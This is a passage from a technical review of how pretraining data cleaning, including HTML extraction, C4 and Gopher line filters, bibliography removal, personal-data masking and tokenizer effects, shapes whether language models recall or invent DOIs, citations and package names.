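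To see whether false answers rose too, the researchers tested one of the models on materials that were in the same snapshot as its training data but not in its training set. Both discoveries and hallucinations increased with the monofact rate. When the researchers made three or five passes over the same data in the second stage of training, the model became less well calibrated at high monofact rates, and the link between monofacts and discovery disappeared.

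These experiments used fine-tuning and a loose definition of a monofact, so they do not show what happens to a fact that appears once in pretraining data. Chemistry limits which formulas are plausible, much as naming conventions limit package names. The results are therefore more relevant to package names than to DOIs, for which the original bound seems the better guide.

### Why a model guesses instead of declining

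A model can avoid the bound by becoming miscalibrated. One that always answered "I don't know" would never invent anything, but its output would look nothing like its training text. Post-training moves models some way in that direction, and how far depends partly on how developers score answers.

Under the usual scoring, which gives nothing for "I don't know", even a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a DOI correctly makes guessing the better policy. Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence target, t, and that an error should cost t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

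p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, an error costs nine points. Guessing the DOI would lose almost nine points on average, so the model would do better to decline.

To decline when it should, a model also needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a "known entity" signal, which responds to familiar names, can suppress a model's tendency to refuse. A model may have learned a name but not a particular fact about it, so the signal could lead it to attempt an answer it doesn't have.

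This suggests that filtering would do the most harm when it removes an identifier but leaves the name familiar. If a filter deletes every page about an obscure paper, the model learns neither the title nor the DOI, and it may decline to give a DOI because the title is unfamiliar. If the filter deletes reference lists but keeps articles that discuss the paper, the title stays familiar while the DOI is lost, and the model can still imitate the format as long as enough other DOIs survive. This is an inference from separate findings, and no known experiment has varied exposure to a name and exposure to its identifier independently.

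The citations GPT-4.1 generated in Niimi's study fit the idea. Most named a real paper but got other details wrong, even though the prompt included an instruction to leave a field blank if unsure. But those details may have been rare in the original text, and the prompt also required five complete records with no explanation, which made it hard for the model to decline.

### What models do when a topic is missing from their training data

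Researchers have filtered certain subjects out of training data to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge. These experiments partially test how exposure affects recall, because they compare models that differ mainly in what the filter removed.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. The researchers then tested the models on questions about this kind of biology. In the harder version of the test, they measured the probability a model gave each possible answer separately, so the model could not choose by comparing the options. The filtered models scored at about chance, with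 no apparent loss of knowledge in unrelated subjects. They did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

This is direct evidence that filtering can reduce recall, at least when it removes most of a topic. It provides little evidence about invention, because O'Brien and colleagues did not train the models to follow instructions, and the tests scored fixed sets of answers, so the models had no way to decline.

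Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, examined free-form answers. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared three ways of keeping medical knowledge out of them: dropping medical documents, replacing individual medical tokens with a placeholder, and leaving medical tokens in the text as context without training the model to predict them.

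After ordinary chat training, the largest models answered common health questions. Filtering individual tokens made the answers less relevant and coherent, and cut correctness at least tenfold. Dropping whole documents had a milder effect. Some answers had nothing to do with the question or repeated the same word. Others were fluent but false, such as one that listed heart disease among possible causes of dry lips. Lacking knowledge did not by itself make these models reliably decline to answer.

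Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse health questions and to answer ordinary ones. They tested the result on new questions:

| Treatment of medical text in pretraining | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens replaced with a placeholder | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Tokens visible, but not predicted | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | Almost none |
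| Documents dropped | Only slightly above this model's rate for ordinary questions | Nearly as frequent as for health questions |

Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal training is easier when the model can distinguish tokens it has learned to predict from tokens it has not. That would explain why placeholders helped. Cohen and colleagues' models also lost a whole category of words when they were trained on text with masked names, and they abstained more often afterward.

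Ordinary cleaning rarely leaves such a clear boundary, because a DOI's format doesn't show whether the model has seen it. Similarly, the filtered medical models' internal states distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model's did, but were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Learning to decline all requests for DOIs might therefore be much easier for a model than learning to decline only those it cannot answer.

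The weaker result for the model that could see medical tokens is also consistent with the idea that familiar words discourage refusal. But the difference from the unfiltered model was small, and the models were tiny by current standards. Neither study tested the supposed worst case, in which an identifier is removed but the name it belongs to is kept.

### Facts that a model has stored but does not produce

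A model may have learned a fact and still rank a false answer above it, so a wrong answer does not prove that cleaning removed the right one from the training data.

In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) looked at models' leading candidate answers as well as their final ones. On PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects, the small open model Qwen3-4B answered 13% of questions correctly, but the right answer was among its leading candidates for 32%. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the figures were 16% and 37%.

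The researchers argue that frequent facts crowd out rare ones. If a corpus mentions red shoes from one brand a thousand times as often as blue shoes from another, a model can do well in training by associating shoes with red, regardless of brand. It will then give the wrong color for the second brand, although the correct statement was in its training data. On this account, recall depends on how often a fact appears relative to competing facts, as well as on its absolute count. A filter that removed rare and common facts in equal proportion would leave this imbalance unchanged, while one that mainly kept popular pages would make it worse.

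Some of the gap may reflect luck, because several guesses are more likely to include the answer than one is. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, offer stronger evidence that models fail to produce facts they have stored. They trained models on factual questions using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and rewarded only correct answers. They removed any test question about a fact covered in the training questions, so the models could not have learned the answers during this stage. Accuracy still rose by about 27% on average relative to the starting level. For Qwen2.5-7B on a set of Google search questions, it rose from 21% to 34%.

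Most of the gain came from answers that the models could already produce occasionally. Before the extra training, the researchers drew 128 answers to each question. Of the questions a model first got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in those 128, but only 6% to 13% of those where it had never appeared. Given 256 attempts per question, the original models could usually produce the facts that the trained models gave on the first attempt.

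The method brought no real improvement on SimpleQA, a harder set on which the three models started at 4% to 5% accuracy. Rare identifiers may be more like those questions than like common trivia. The reward also gave no credit for declining to answer, so this kind of training could encourage models to guess identifiers they never learned.

A model may be able to recall each relevant fact but fail to use the facts together. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases. They made many of these errors even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Writing a citation is a similar task, because the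 model must match a title, an author and a number that all belong to the same paper and not to a better-known one like it.

Repeated sampling could help distinguish identifiers a model never learned from those it learned but rarely produces. A model is very unlikely to guess the right DOI by chance, so if the correct string appears even once in 128 attempts, the model has probably learned it, and data cleaning did not remove every mention. If the string never appears, cleaning may have removed it, the web may have had too few mentions, or the model may have learned it too weakly to produce it in 128 attempts.

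## Text extraction and boilerplate removal

Extraction is the first cleaning step, and later steps work only on the text it leaves. Most large open corpora made since 2023 use one of three free extractors. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC uses jusText; FineWeb and RefinedWeb use trafilatura; and DCLM, a corpus built for comparing cleaning methods, uses resiliparse. All three extractors follow fixed rules, so one can work out what each would do to a page that contains exact identifiers.

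### How the three extractors choose text

jusText splits a page into blocks such as paragraphs, list items and table cells, and tries to keep those that contain full sentences. It measures each block's length, the share of its characters that are inside links, and the share of its words that are common ones such as "the" and "of". With the default thresholds, which appear in NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.justext*, a page of software documentation, jusText applies these tests in order:

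1. A block with more than 20% of its characters inside links is bad.
2. A block of fewer than 70 characters is bad if it contains any link, and "short" if it contains none.
3. A block in which fewer than 30% of the words are common ones is bad.
4. A block of more than 200 characters in which at least 32% of the words are common ones is good.
5. Any other block is "near-good".

Docs.rs' *justext 0.2.0*, which documents a Rust version of the program, describes a second stage that classifies short and near-good blocks as good or bad based on their neighbours. A short block between two good blocks becomes good. If the nearest good or bad block is good on one side and bad on the other, the short block usually becomes bad. A near-good block becomes bad only if its neighbours on both sides are bad.

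Trafilatura, which Barbaresi introduced in *Trafilatura* (2021), relies more on HTML tags. It removes parts of the page tagged or labelled as menus or advertising, deletes sections and paragraphs that consist mostly of links, and handles paragraphs, lists, code and tables separately. It then compares its result with those of other programs. In the current source code, Trafilatura switches to the readability algorithm if it finds more than twice as much text, and may also switch if its own result contains more tables than paragraphs. If the result is still very short or contains leftover boilerplate, it tries jusText with looser thresholds.

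Resiliparse is the simplest of the three. Its manual, *HTML2Text*, describes rules that remove navigation blocks, sidebars, footers, some advertisements and invisible elements. Resiliparse keeps the remaining text without checking for common words.

### A worked example

A hypothetical documentation page for a Python package opens with a menu of links and a 300-character introduction, followed by the command "pip install examplepkg==2.4.1" and a table of the Python versions each release supports. The sentence "The sorting method comes from Rossi and Chen (2021)" follows the table. The authors' names and the year link to the article's DOI, which does not appear in the visible text. The page ends with a footer.

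With default settings, the rules lead to these results:

| Part of the page | jusText | Trafilatura | Resiliparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Install command | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| Version table | Dropped | Kept, with bars between cells | Kept, with spaces between cells |
| Sentence with the reference | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| DOI behind the link | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

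jusText drops the reference because 21 of the sentence's 52 characters, or 40%, are inside the link. The install command has only 29 characters and no link, so its neighbours decide. The introduction above it is good, but the nearest block below it that is not short is the rejected reference, so jusText drops the command. The same happens to the table's cells. If a second long paragraph followed the table, jusText would keep both the command and the cells. A code sample of 70 characters or more would fail in either case, because code contains few common words.

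Researchers at Masaryk University developed the program jusText, and the university lists tables and short notes among the things it removes. Li and colleagues found that it generally deletes tables and often leaves out code.

The documentation of the other two extractors mostly supports the results in the table. Trafilatura's *Python usage* describes tables as included by default and link addresses as optional, and Trafilatura's function definitions set the link option to false. The code for its main extractor recognises blocks with standard code tags and copies them whole. Resiliparse's documentation is inconsistent. The manual's examples show link addresses only when the user asks for them, but the technical reference gives their inclusion as the default. The output that Li and colleagues reproduce agrees with the manual. One of their pages includes an instruction to click on a row of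 numbers, and the extracted text contains the numbers without any addresses.

Trafilatura and resiliparse can keep a link's text but drop its address, so a model trained on their output could learn that Rossi and Chen wrote about sorting but never see their DOI. Losing an identifier while keeping the name it belongs to seems most likely to lead a model to invent one. The loss affects only identifiers that appear solely in a link's address. Extractors treat a DOI printed in a reference list as ordinary text, although later rules may delete the whole list.

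The same extractor can produce different results because developers add their own settings. NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse* documents a version of resiliparse that also requires, by default, at least 32% of words to be common ones. The install command contains no common words, so it would fail this test even though resiliparse alone would keep it.

### What changes when only the extractor changes

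Li and colleagues ran all three extractors on the same Common Crawl pages and put each output through the same filters and deduplication. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, 61% survived in only one. The filters run on the extracted text, so a page can pass with one extractor and fail with another.

The differences were sometimes concentrated in particular websites. In 7.6% of domains with at least 50 surviving pages, 80% or more of those pages came from a single extractor. Changing extractors could remove most of a site that documents a particular package. Combining the pages from all three extractors, with somewhat looser quality thresholds for two of them, produced 71% more text than resiliparse alone, or 58% more after another round of deduplication. The extra text could make rare identifiers appear more often in the training data, but nobody has tested whether it does.

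These differences barely showed up in standard benchmark scores. Models with 7 billion weights averaged 42.6 on 22 tests when trained on text extracted by resiliparse, 41.9 with trafilatura and 41.2 with jusText. In smaller models, repeating the training with the same extractor changed the average by about as much as switching extractors did.

The researchers then found larger gaps on pages with tables or code. For tables, they collected pages with at least one substantial data table and made the extracted text 20% of the training mix. They tested the models on WikiTableQuestions, which supplies a table and asks a question about it. For code, they added pages such as tutorials, along with ordinary source code, to the last stage of training. They tested these models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in five languages.

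| Extractor for the added pages | Table questions | HumanEval average |
|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 11.9 | 25.0 |
| Trafilatura | 3.7 | 24.0 |
| jusText | 1.6 | 21.4 |
| None (pages not added) | 1.1 | 22.5 |

On table questions, the model trained on resiliparse's text scored 10.3 points higher than the one trained on jusText's, partly because jusText kept much less text from these pages, 21 billion tokens compared with resiliparse's 62 billion. But trafilatura kept 59 billion, and the model trained on its text still scored less than a third as high as resiliparse's. Li and colleagues could not determine whether the format of the tables or missing cells caused that gap.

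The largest difference on HumanEval was 3.6 points, again between resiliparse and jusText. Adding code pages processed by jusText lowered the score, perhaps because much of the remaining text explained code that jusText had removed. However, the evidence is weaker for code than for tables. When the researchers trained models from scratch, those given the extra pages scored between 16.1 and 18.6, depending on the extractor, while the model without them scored 18.9. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the larger training runs to measure random variation.

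An extractor can keep a table but corrupt its values. One of the study's examples is an online encyclopedia entry for the Pokémon Whiscash, with a table of its moves. jusText removed the table, and trafilatura failed to keep its contents. Resiliparse kept the rows, but it gave one move's power as "08080" and its accuracy as "09090%", when the real values are 80 and 90%. The extra digits are probably sorting keys, 080 and 090, that a browser does not display. A release table with similar hidden keys would teach a model false version numbers, and counting missing identifiers would not reveal the error.

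### A model as the extractor

In *AICC*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) replaced most of these rules with a small language model. Their extractor, MinerU-HTML, divides a page into blocks, has the model label each one "main" or "other", and copies the main blocks from the original page. Because the model only chooses labels, it can omit an identifier but cannot rewrite one. To save computing time, the researchers ran the model on about 0.4% of pages and turned its decisions into rules for other pages with the same layout.

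The team tested it on 545 web pages rich in formulas, code and tables, for which people had prepared correct versions. For code and formulas, they measured similarity as

1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer string),

where the edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table score works in a similar way but compares the arrangement of cells.

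| Extractor | Code blocks | Formulas | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU-HTML | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Trafilatura | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Resiliparse | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

Resiliparse may have kept more than 6% of the code despite its score of 0.06. Ma and colleagues report that it often omits the markers that show where a code block begins and ends, while trafilatura often strips indentation. If the scoring program finds code by its markers, as seems likely, unmarked code would score close to zero even if every character were intact. The table scores have a similar problem. Resiliparse scored lowest on tables, yet its text produced the best results on table questions in the study by Li and colleagues.

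As with Niimi's similarity scores, a wrong digit barely lowers the score. A 1,000-character code block with one wrong digit in a version number still scores 0.999.

Ma and colleagues built both MinerU-HTML and the benchmark on which it scored highest, beating trafilatura 0.82 to 0.64 in overall text extraction. Its lead was much smaller, 0.80 to 0.78, on a separate benchmark that combines older datasets from other researchers. That benchmark uses plain text, so it gives no credit for preserving the format of code or tables.

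The team also trained pairs of models with 1.5 billion weights on 62 billion tokens each. Both corpora came from the same two Common Crawl snapshots and went through the same filters, but one was extracted with MinerU-HTML and the other with trafilatura. The MinerU-HTML model averaged 50.8% on 13 benchmarks, against 49.7% for the trafilatura model. The gain was largest on general knowledge, at 1.9 points. But the trafilatura model was very slightly ahead at one of the last three checkpoints.

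In one comparison relevant to citations, the study found that Trafilatura missed the title and author on a web page about a dissertation, while MinerU-HTML kept them. The annotators counted the reference sections of academic papers as main content, but the study gives no separate score for those sections.

### Why average scores hide these losses

A failure on one kind of text has little effect on an average over many tests. If a model lost 10 points on one of the 22 tests that Li and colleagues used, its average would fall by less than half a point. Repeated runs of their smaller models often differed by more than that.

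The same paper compares two finished models with nearly equal averages on the 22 tests, DCLM-7B-8k at 56.0 and Llama-3-8B at 56.5. On table questions, they scored 5.0 and 29.3. When the researchers repeated the last stage of DCLM's training with tables extracted by resiliparse and blended the resulting model with the original, its table score rose to 22.4. Its general average hardly changed, at 55.7, so that average alone would not have revealed the weakness or the improvement.

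Even the specialised tests do not measure recall of identifiers. WikiTableQuestions puts the table in the prompt, so a model can answer without remembering any of its values. HumanEval provides the start of a function and checks whether the completed code works, which seldom requires knowing the name of an installable package. The 13 benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used cover general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Neither team tested whether its models could recall a DOI, a URL or a version number without the source in the prompt, although both had models suited to such a test because they differed mainly in how their training text was extracted.

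### Extracting pages again

Text lost at this stage may be recoverable, because Common Crawl stores the original HTML and developers can process it again with a better extractor. Makers of mathematical datasets have done this because general extractors handle equations unreliably. Li and colleagues describe how OpenWebMath and InfiMM-WebMath modified resiliparse for this purpose.

The developers of Nemotron-CC-Math, a 2025 dataset, took web addresses from existing mathematical datasets and extracted the pages again with lynx, a text-only browser that preserves equations and code more reliably. A language model then cleaned the output. Many of the pages also contained code, and the Nemotron-CC-Math paper reports that the new extraction made models better at writing programs, though this does not show that they recalled package names better.

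This approach works best for material that developers know they are missing. Equations look broken when extraction fails, but a sentence that loses a DOI contained in a link still reads normally.

### PDFs and "vegetative electron microscopy"

Many scientific papers are available mainly as PDFs, which create different errors. A PDF records where characters sit on the page but often not their reading order, so software has to work out where each column begins and ends. For older papers that exist only as scans, the software must first recognise the characters in an image.

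"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that appears to have come from faulty text extraction. In 2025 Aaron Snoswell and two colleagues at Queensland University of Technology traced it to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitised the papers joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase later appeared in English in two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, probably because of an unrelated mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique. The Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. By 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

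The Queensland team tested whether language models had learned the false phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers considered Common Crawl the most likely source.

The joined columns are strong evidence for how the phrase arose, because anyone can compare the printed pages with the digital text. It is less certain how the phrase reached the models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their training data, and the models could have learned it from the Iranian papers or from later ones that repeated it. The prompts also came from the papers in which the error began, so a model that completed them may have been reproducing a memorised passage. The test also does not show that a model wrote the phrase in any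 particular paper, since authors can produce it by mistranslation or copy it from one another.

The same kind of extraction error could damage references, although the phrase is not an exact identifier and the error added a false string instead of removing a true one. In a narrow column, a long DOI may continue on a second line, and software that misreads the layout could cut it short, insert a space or attach words from the next column. No known study has measured how often this happens in training corpora or whether models repeat the damaged DOIs.

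## Rules that delete or mask lines, reference lists and strings

After extraction, fixed rules decide which lines and pages stay in a corpus. Other rules cut the reference lists out of papers or replace strings that look like personal data. Developers have published many of these rules, so anyone can work out how they affect a particular line. Their effect on a model's recall is mostly inferred, because the teams that tested them measured general ability.

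### Rules for lines and pages of web text

Many corpora borrow rules from C4, a collection of English web text that Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, built from one month of Common Crawl. They wanted natural English and thought source code unlikely to help. Four of their rules affect identifiers:

- A line stays only if it ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
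- A line must have at least three words.
- Any line containing the word "Javascript" goes, because many pages carry warnings to switch JavaScript on.
- A whole page goes if it contains a curly bracket, which is common in code, or has fewer than five sentences.

A Dutch project's version of the cleaning code, hosted on Hugging Face, also deletes bracketed numbers and the labels "edit" and "citation needed", all of which appear in Wikipedia articles. In a paper with numbered references, this removes the number from both the sentence and the matching entry in the list, so the text no longer shows which source supports which claim.

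The Dutch code also applies the curly-bracket test only to lines that have passed the punctuation and length tests. Lines of code rarely end with sentence punctuation, so these earlier tests can remove the code samples from a page of software documentation and leave the prose around them. A model trained on that page would learn what a package does without seeing the command that installs it.

The other widely copied set of rules comes from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher model. These rules drop whole pages. They drop a page if it has fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, if its average word is shorter than 3 or longer than 10 characters, or if it has more than one hash sign or ellipsis for every ten words. They also drop a page if more than 90% of its lines start with a bullet point, or if it repeats words or phrases too often. DeepMind applied these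 tests to web pages but not to its code or Wikipedia data. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual corpus, still follows Gopher in requiring at least two common words, such as "the", in each document.

A filter on average word length counts each web address as one very long word. If a page has 80 ordinary words averaging 5 characters and 20 addresses of 40 characters, the average is 12 and the filter removes the page. A reference list is less likely to be removed, because an entry with 24 ordinary words and one 35-character DOI link averages about 6 characters per word.

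The next table applies both sets of rules to six invented lines. The C4 columns assume that the rest of the page passes. The Gopher column assumes a page of several hundred words that consists almost entirely of similar lines.

| Line | C4 rules | C4 rules without the punctuation test | Gopher rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| pip install examplepkg==2.4.1 | Dropped | Kept | Dropped (no common words) |
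| version = "2.4.1" | Kept | Kept | Dropped (no common words) |
| • 2.4.1: fixed a crash in the sort function | Dropped | Kept | Dropped (too many bullets) |
| Rossi, A., and Chen, B. (2021). The theory of sorting. Journal of Examples, 12(3), 45–67. | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The same reference, ending in doi:10.5555/abc.2021 | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| The package sorts large tables quickly. | Kept | Kept | Kept |

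C4's rules keep the reference that ends with its page range and drop the one that ends with a DOI. APA style, which is standard in psychology, puts no full stop after a DOI, so the punctuation test removes the entries with DOIs from an APA reference list. The configuration line is kept only because it happens to end in a quotation mark and the spaces around its equals sign bring it up to three words.

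Developers disagree about the punctuation test. Penedo and colleagues found that it improved HellaSwag scores more than any other single C4 rule, but left it out of FineWeb because it removed about 30% of the tokens. They kept the curly-bracket rule. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also rejected the test, after finding that many of the documents it excluded were acceptable. *Dolma* (2024) used the punctuation test but no other C4 rule, because small models did best with the test and Gopher's rules combined. The FineWeb and Dolma researchers both trained models with and without the test, but did not report whether it affected recall of DOIs.

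All five models in Churilov's tests invented JavaScript packages less often than Python ones. This is weak evidence that C4's rules are not a major cause of invented package names, since the rules should affect JavaScript more than Python. JavaScript code is full of curly brackets, and one rule targets the language's name. The evidence is weak because npm's larger registry makes a guessed name more likely to exist, and because models also learn package names from code repositories, which developers clean differently.

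### Reference lists in scientific papers

In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) describe Meta models trained partly on arXiv papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language many scientists use. Following an earlier model's recipe, they deleted each paper's bibliography and everything before its first section, which normally includes the title, authors and abstract. They do not mention deleting citations from the running text, so these presumably stayed.

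In LaTeX, an in-text citation is a command containing a short key, such as rossi2021sorting, which the typesetting program looks up in the bibliography. After this cleaning removes the bibliography, the training text still has the key next to the claim it supports, but not the journal, page range or DOI. The key often contains a surname, a year and a word from the title, which is enough for a model to start a plausible reference but not to complete it correctly.

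Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) removed bibliographies in the same way when they built *RedPajama*, an open copy of LLaMA's training data that includes 28 billion tokens from arXiv. Their files store each paper's arXiv number and web address separately from the text that models usually train on. The Dolma dataset includes these arXiv files, and the team that trained the K2 model also reused them, so one cleaning decision affected several models.

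Removing bibliographies is a well-documented case of cleaning that deletes identifiers but leaves mentions of the works they belong to. It may still have little effect on recall, because arXiv papers made up only 2.5% of LLaMA's training mix, while web text, which can contain reference lists, made up 82%. None of these teams compared models trained with and without bibliographies.

### Package names in code files

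Weber and colleagues kept only GitHub files whose extensions were on a fixed list. The list includes Python and JavaScript source files, XML and Markdown, but not .json, .toml, .txt, .yaml or .lock. Programmers use the excluded types to record which packages a project needs, often with exact versions. The filter therefore removes requirements.txt and pyproject.toml for Python, package.json for JavaScript and Cargo.toml for Rust. It also removes .bib files, in which scientists store references.

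Many package names remain in README files, installation scripts and import statements. But import statements give module names, which can differ from package names. A model trained on the filtered data would still see cv2 in many programs but would see fewer of the files that list opencv-python, so the filter could make models more likely to confuse the two kinds of name.

Many Java projects list their packages in a file called pom.xml, which this filter keeps, so comparing Java with Python could test whether losing such files causes models to invent package names. If it does, training on the filtered data instead of all the files should increase invented names less in Java than in Python. No known study has made this comparison.

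### Masking strings that look like personal data

Developers often find personal data with regular expressions, patterns that describe the form of a string. The pattern for IP addresses in *SantaCoder* (2023), a paper on a code model, matches four numbers from 0 to 255 separated by dots. Most packages have three-part version numbers, such as 2.4.1, which do not match. Oracle's database version 12.1.0.2 matches, but Chrome's 120.0.6099.109 does not because 6099 is greater than 255.

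The same paper's pattern for e-mail addresses matches git@github.com, which begins many addresses for downloading code. SantaCoder's developers replaced e-mail addresses with five random characters followed by @example.com. Unless another step made an exception, this would have broken those download addresses.

Replacing an identifier can do more harm than deleting it, because the model then learns a false one. *StarCoder* (2023) describes a later code model whose developers replaced each IP address in the training data with one of five made-up ones. They left private addresses unchanged, including every address beginning with 10. If the detector mistook version numbers for IP addresses, 12.1.0.2 would change but 10.1.0.2 would not. However, the detector was a trained model, and it outperformed the patterns used for SantaCoder.

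Long numbers can look like telephone numbers. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a survey of training corpora, reports that ISBNs, the identifying numbers of books, are a common false match and adds rules to exclude them. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter detector, which rejects a match if another digit follows it, checks the surrounding text for ISBNs and part numbers, and checks that the area code is valid.

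*mOSCAR* (2024), which describes a multilingual corpus of text and images, uses much broader patterns. Its telephone pattern matches any number of 5 to 24 digits, and a page range such as 945-963 if it is written with a plain hyphen. Its passport pattern matches any string of 6 to 15 capital letters and digits, including a 13-digit ISBN without hyphens. Both patterns must match a whole string, so an identifier within a sentence is safe unless the software checks each word separately.

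The published accuracy figures say little about identifiers. StarCoder's detector has an F1 score above 90% for IP addresses. This score combines precision (P), the share of flagged strings that really are addresses, with recall (R), the share of real addresses found:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

If the detector found every address, an F1 of 90% would mean a precision of 82%, so 18% of the flagged strings would not be addresses. The StarCoder team also reports many false positives for passwords and access keys. None of these papers reports how many false matches were version numbers, DOIs or page ranges.

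### Galactica and training models to cite

Three months before LLaMA, Meta had released Galactica, which took the opposite approach. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, trained models on 106 billion tokens of mostly scientific text, repeating the data about four times. They replaced each citation with the cited paper's title and first author's surname, between special markers, so that the reference appeared in the training text where an author had used it. A user could then get a citation from the model by ending a passage with the opening marker.

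The team tested the models on 644 machine-learning methods and datasets, 110 concepts from other fields, and 1,869 passages from arXiv papers that the models had not been trained on. For each, the model had to name the right paper from memory:

| System | Machine-learning concepts | Other concepts | Passages from papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 125 million weights | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion weights | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
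| Galactica, 120 billion weights | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Keyword search | 30.9% | 17.3% | 5.3% |
| Neural search, tuned on citations | 27.6% | 11.8% | 8.2% |

These results, now four years old, show that a model can learn many citations when its training text keeps them. The team did not train a matching model without citations, so we can't tell how much the markers helped. The test was also easier than producing a full reference, since it did not require DOIs, volumes or page numbers.

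Taylor and colleagues also tried replacing the titles with alphanumeric codes. Titles gave more accurate citations, but small models invented titles more often than codes. The smaller models were also biased towards papers that appear often in the corpus, and this bias shrank as model size increased.

A later test was much less favourable to Galactica. *Benchmark for Evaluation and Analysis of Citation Recommendation Models* (2024) compared Galactica models of up to 6.7 billion weights with BM25, a standard keyword search method. In computer science, the 6.7-billion-weight model put the right paper among its first ten suggestions 4.1% of the time, against 19.4% for BM25. For papers with no citations, the figures were 0.3% and 38.2%. The two studies used different papers and search set-ups, which may explain why their results differ on which method is better. The result for uncited papers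 is what one would expect if Galactica learned references from the places where authors cite them.

Later work extended the idea beyond scientific papers. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) trains models to cite any document in their pretraining data. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each document a permanent identifier and continues a model's pretraining so that it associates facts with those identifiers. The simpler of its two methods puts the identifier once at the end of the document, and the other adds synthetic text that restates the facts in varied forms. Both methods add identifiers to the training data, unlike rules that remove bibliographies.

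### Tokens that outlast their text

Tokenizers sometimes let researchers see directly what happens when a string is missing from a model's training data. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and developers build it before training the model. It starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges pieces that often occur next to each other in a sample of text, so a string that is common in the sample can become a single token. If the model then trains on different text, it may rarely or never see that token.

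The best-known example is SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit username that became a token in the vocabulary of GPT-2. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for tokens like it in more than twenty open models. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and tokens that never occur in training end up with similar embeddings. The researchers averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused and measured how far every other token was from that average:

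C = 1 − (e · u)/(|e||u|),

where e is the token's embedding, u is the average, and a low C suggests that the token had little training. They then gave the model repetitive prompts that would lead it to repeat any normal token. If the model never gave a token a probability of even 1%, they counted it as under-trained. Such tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

Two comparisons connect the failures to the training data. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were trained on the same dataset, and 10 of the 993 tokens tested were under-trained. OLMo uses almost the same vocabulary but was trained on other data, and had 178 under-trained tokens. GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different text. SolidGoldMagikarp is under-trained in both, but is not among the confirmed cases in GPT-2. For OLMo, whose training data is public, Land and Bartolo counted how often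 each token occurred, and the counts closely tracked their measure of under-training.

This comes close to showing directly that missing text makes a model fail on a particular string. The tokenizer is evidence that the string was once common, and the model cannot repeat it even when it is in the prompt. But the comparisons do not isolate the effect of filtering, since the text may be missing because the developers chose another dataset. Tokenizer design also affects the number of under-trained tokens. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers built from the same corpus and finds far fewer such tokens with the one that also merges whole words into phrases.

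One under-trained token in Qwen1.5 72B Chat is typingsJapgolly, which seems to be a package prefix in Scala code that a conversion tool generates. If the developers built the tokenizer and then filtered generated code out of the training data, that would explain why the token had so little training, but no known study has checked this.

Most rare package names and citations differ from under-trained tokens because the tokenizer splits them into common pieces. A model that has never seen examplepkg has seen "example" and "pkg" many times, so it can copy the name from a prompt and combine the same pieces into other names, but it has not learned that this particular combination exists. *GlitchMiner* (2024) describes how under-trained tokens tend to produce repetitive, nonsensical or unrelated text, whereas a missing package name can lead to a plausible false one. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes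 to repair under-trained tokens in finished models by splitting the text differently. That could let a model read and copy the string, but it would not supply facts missing from its training data.

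## Deduplication and the loss of repetition

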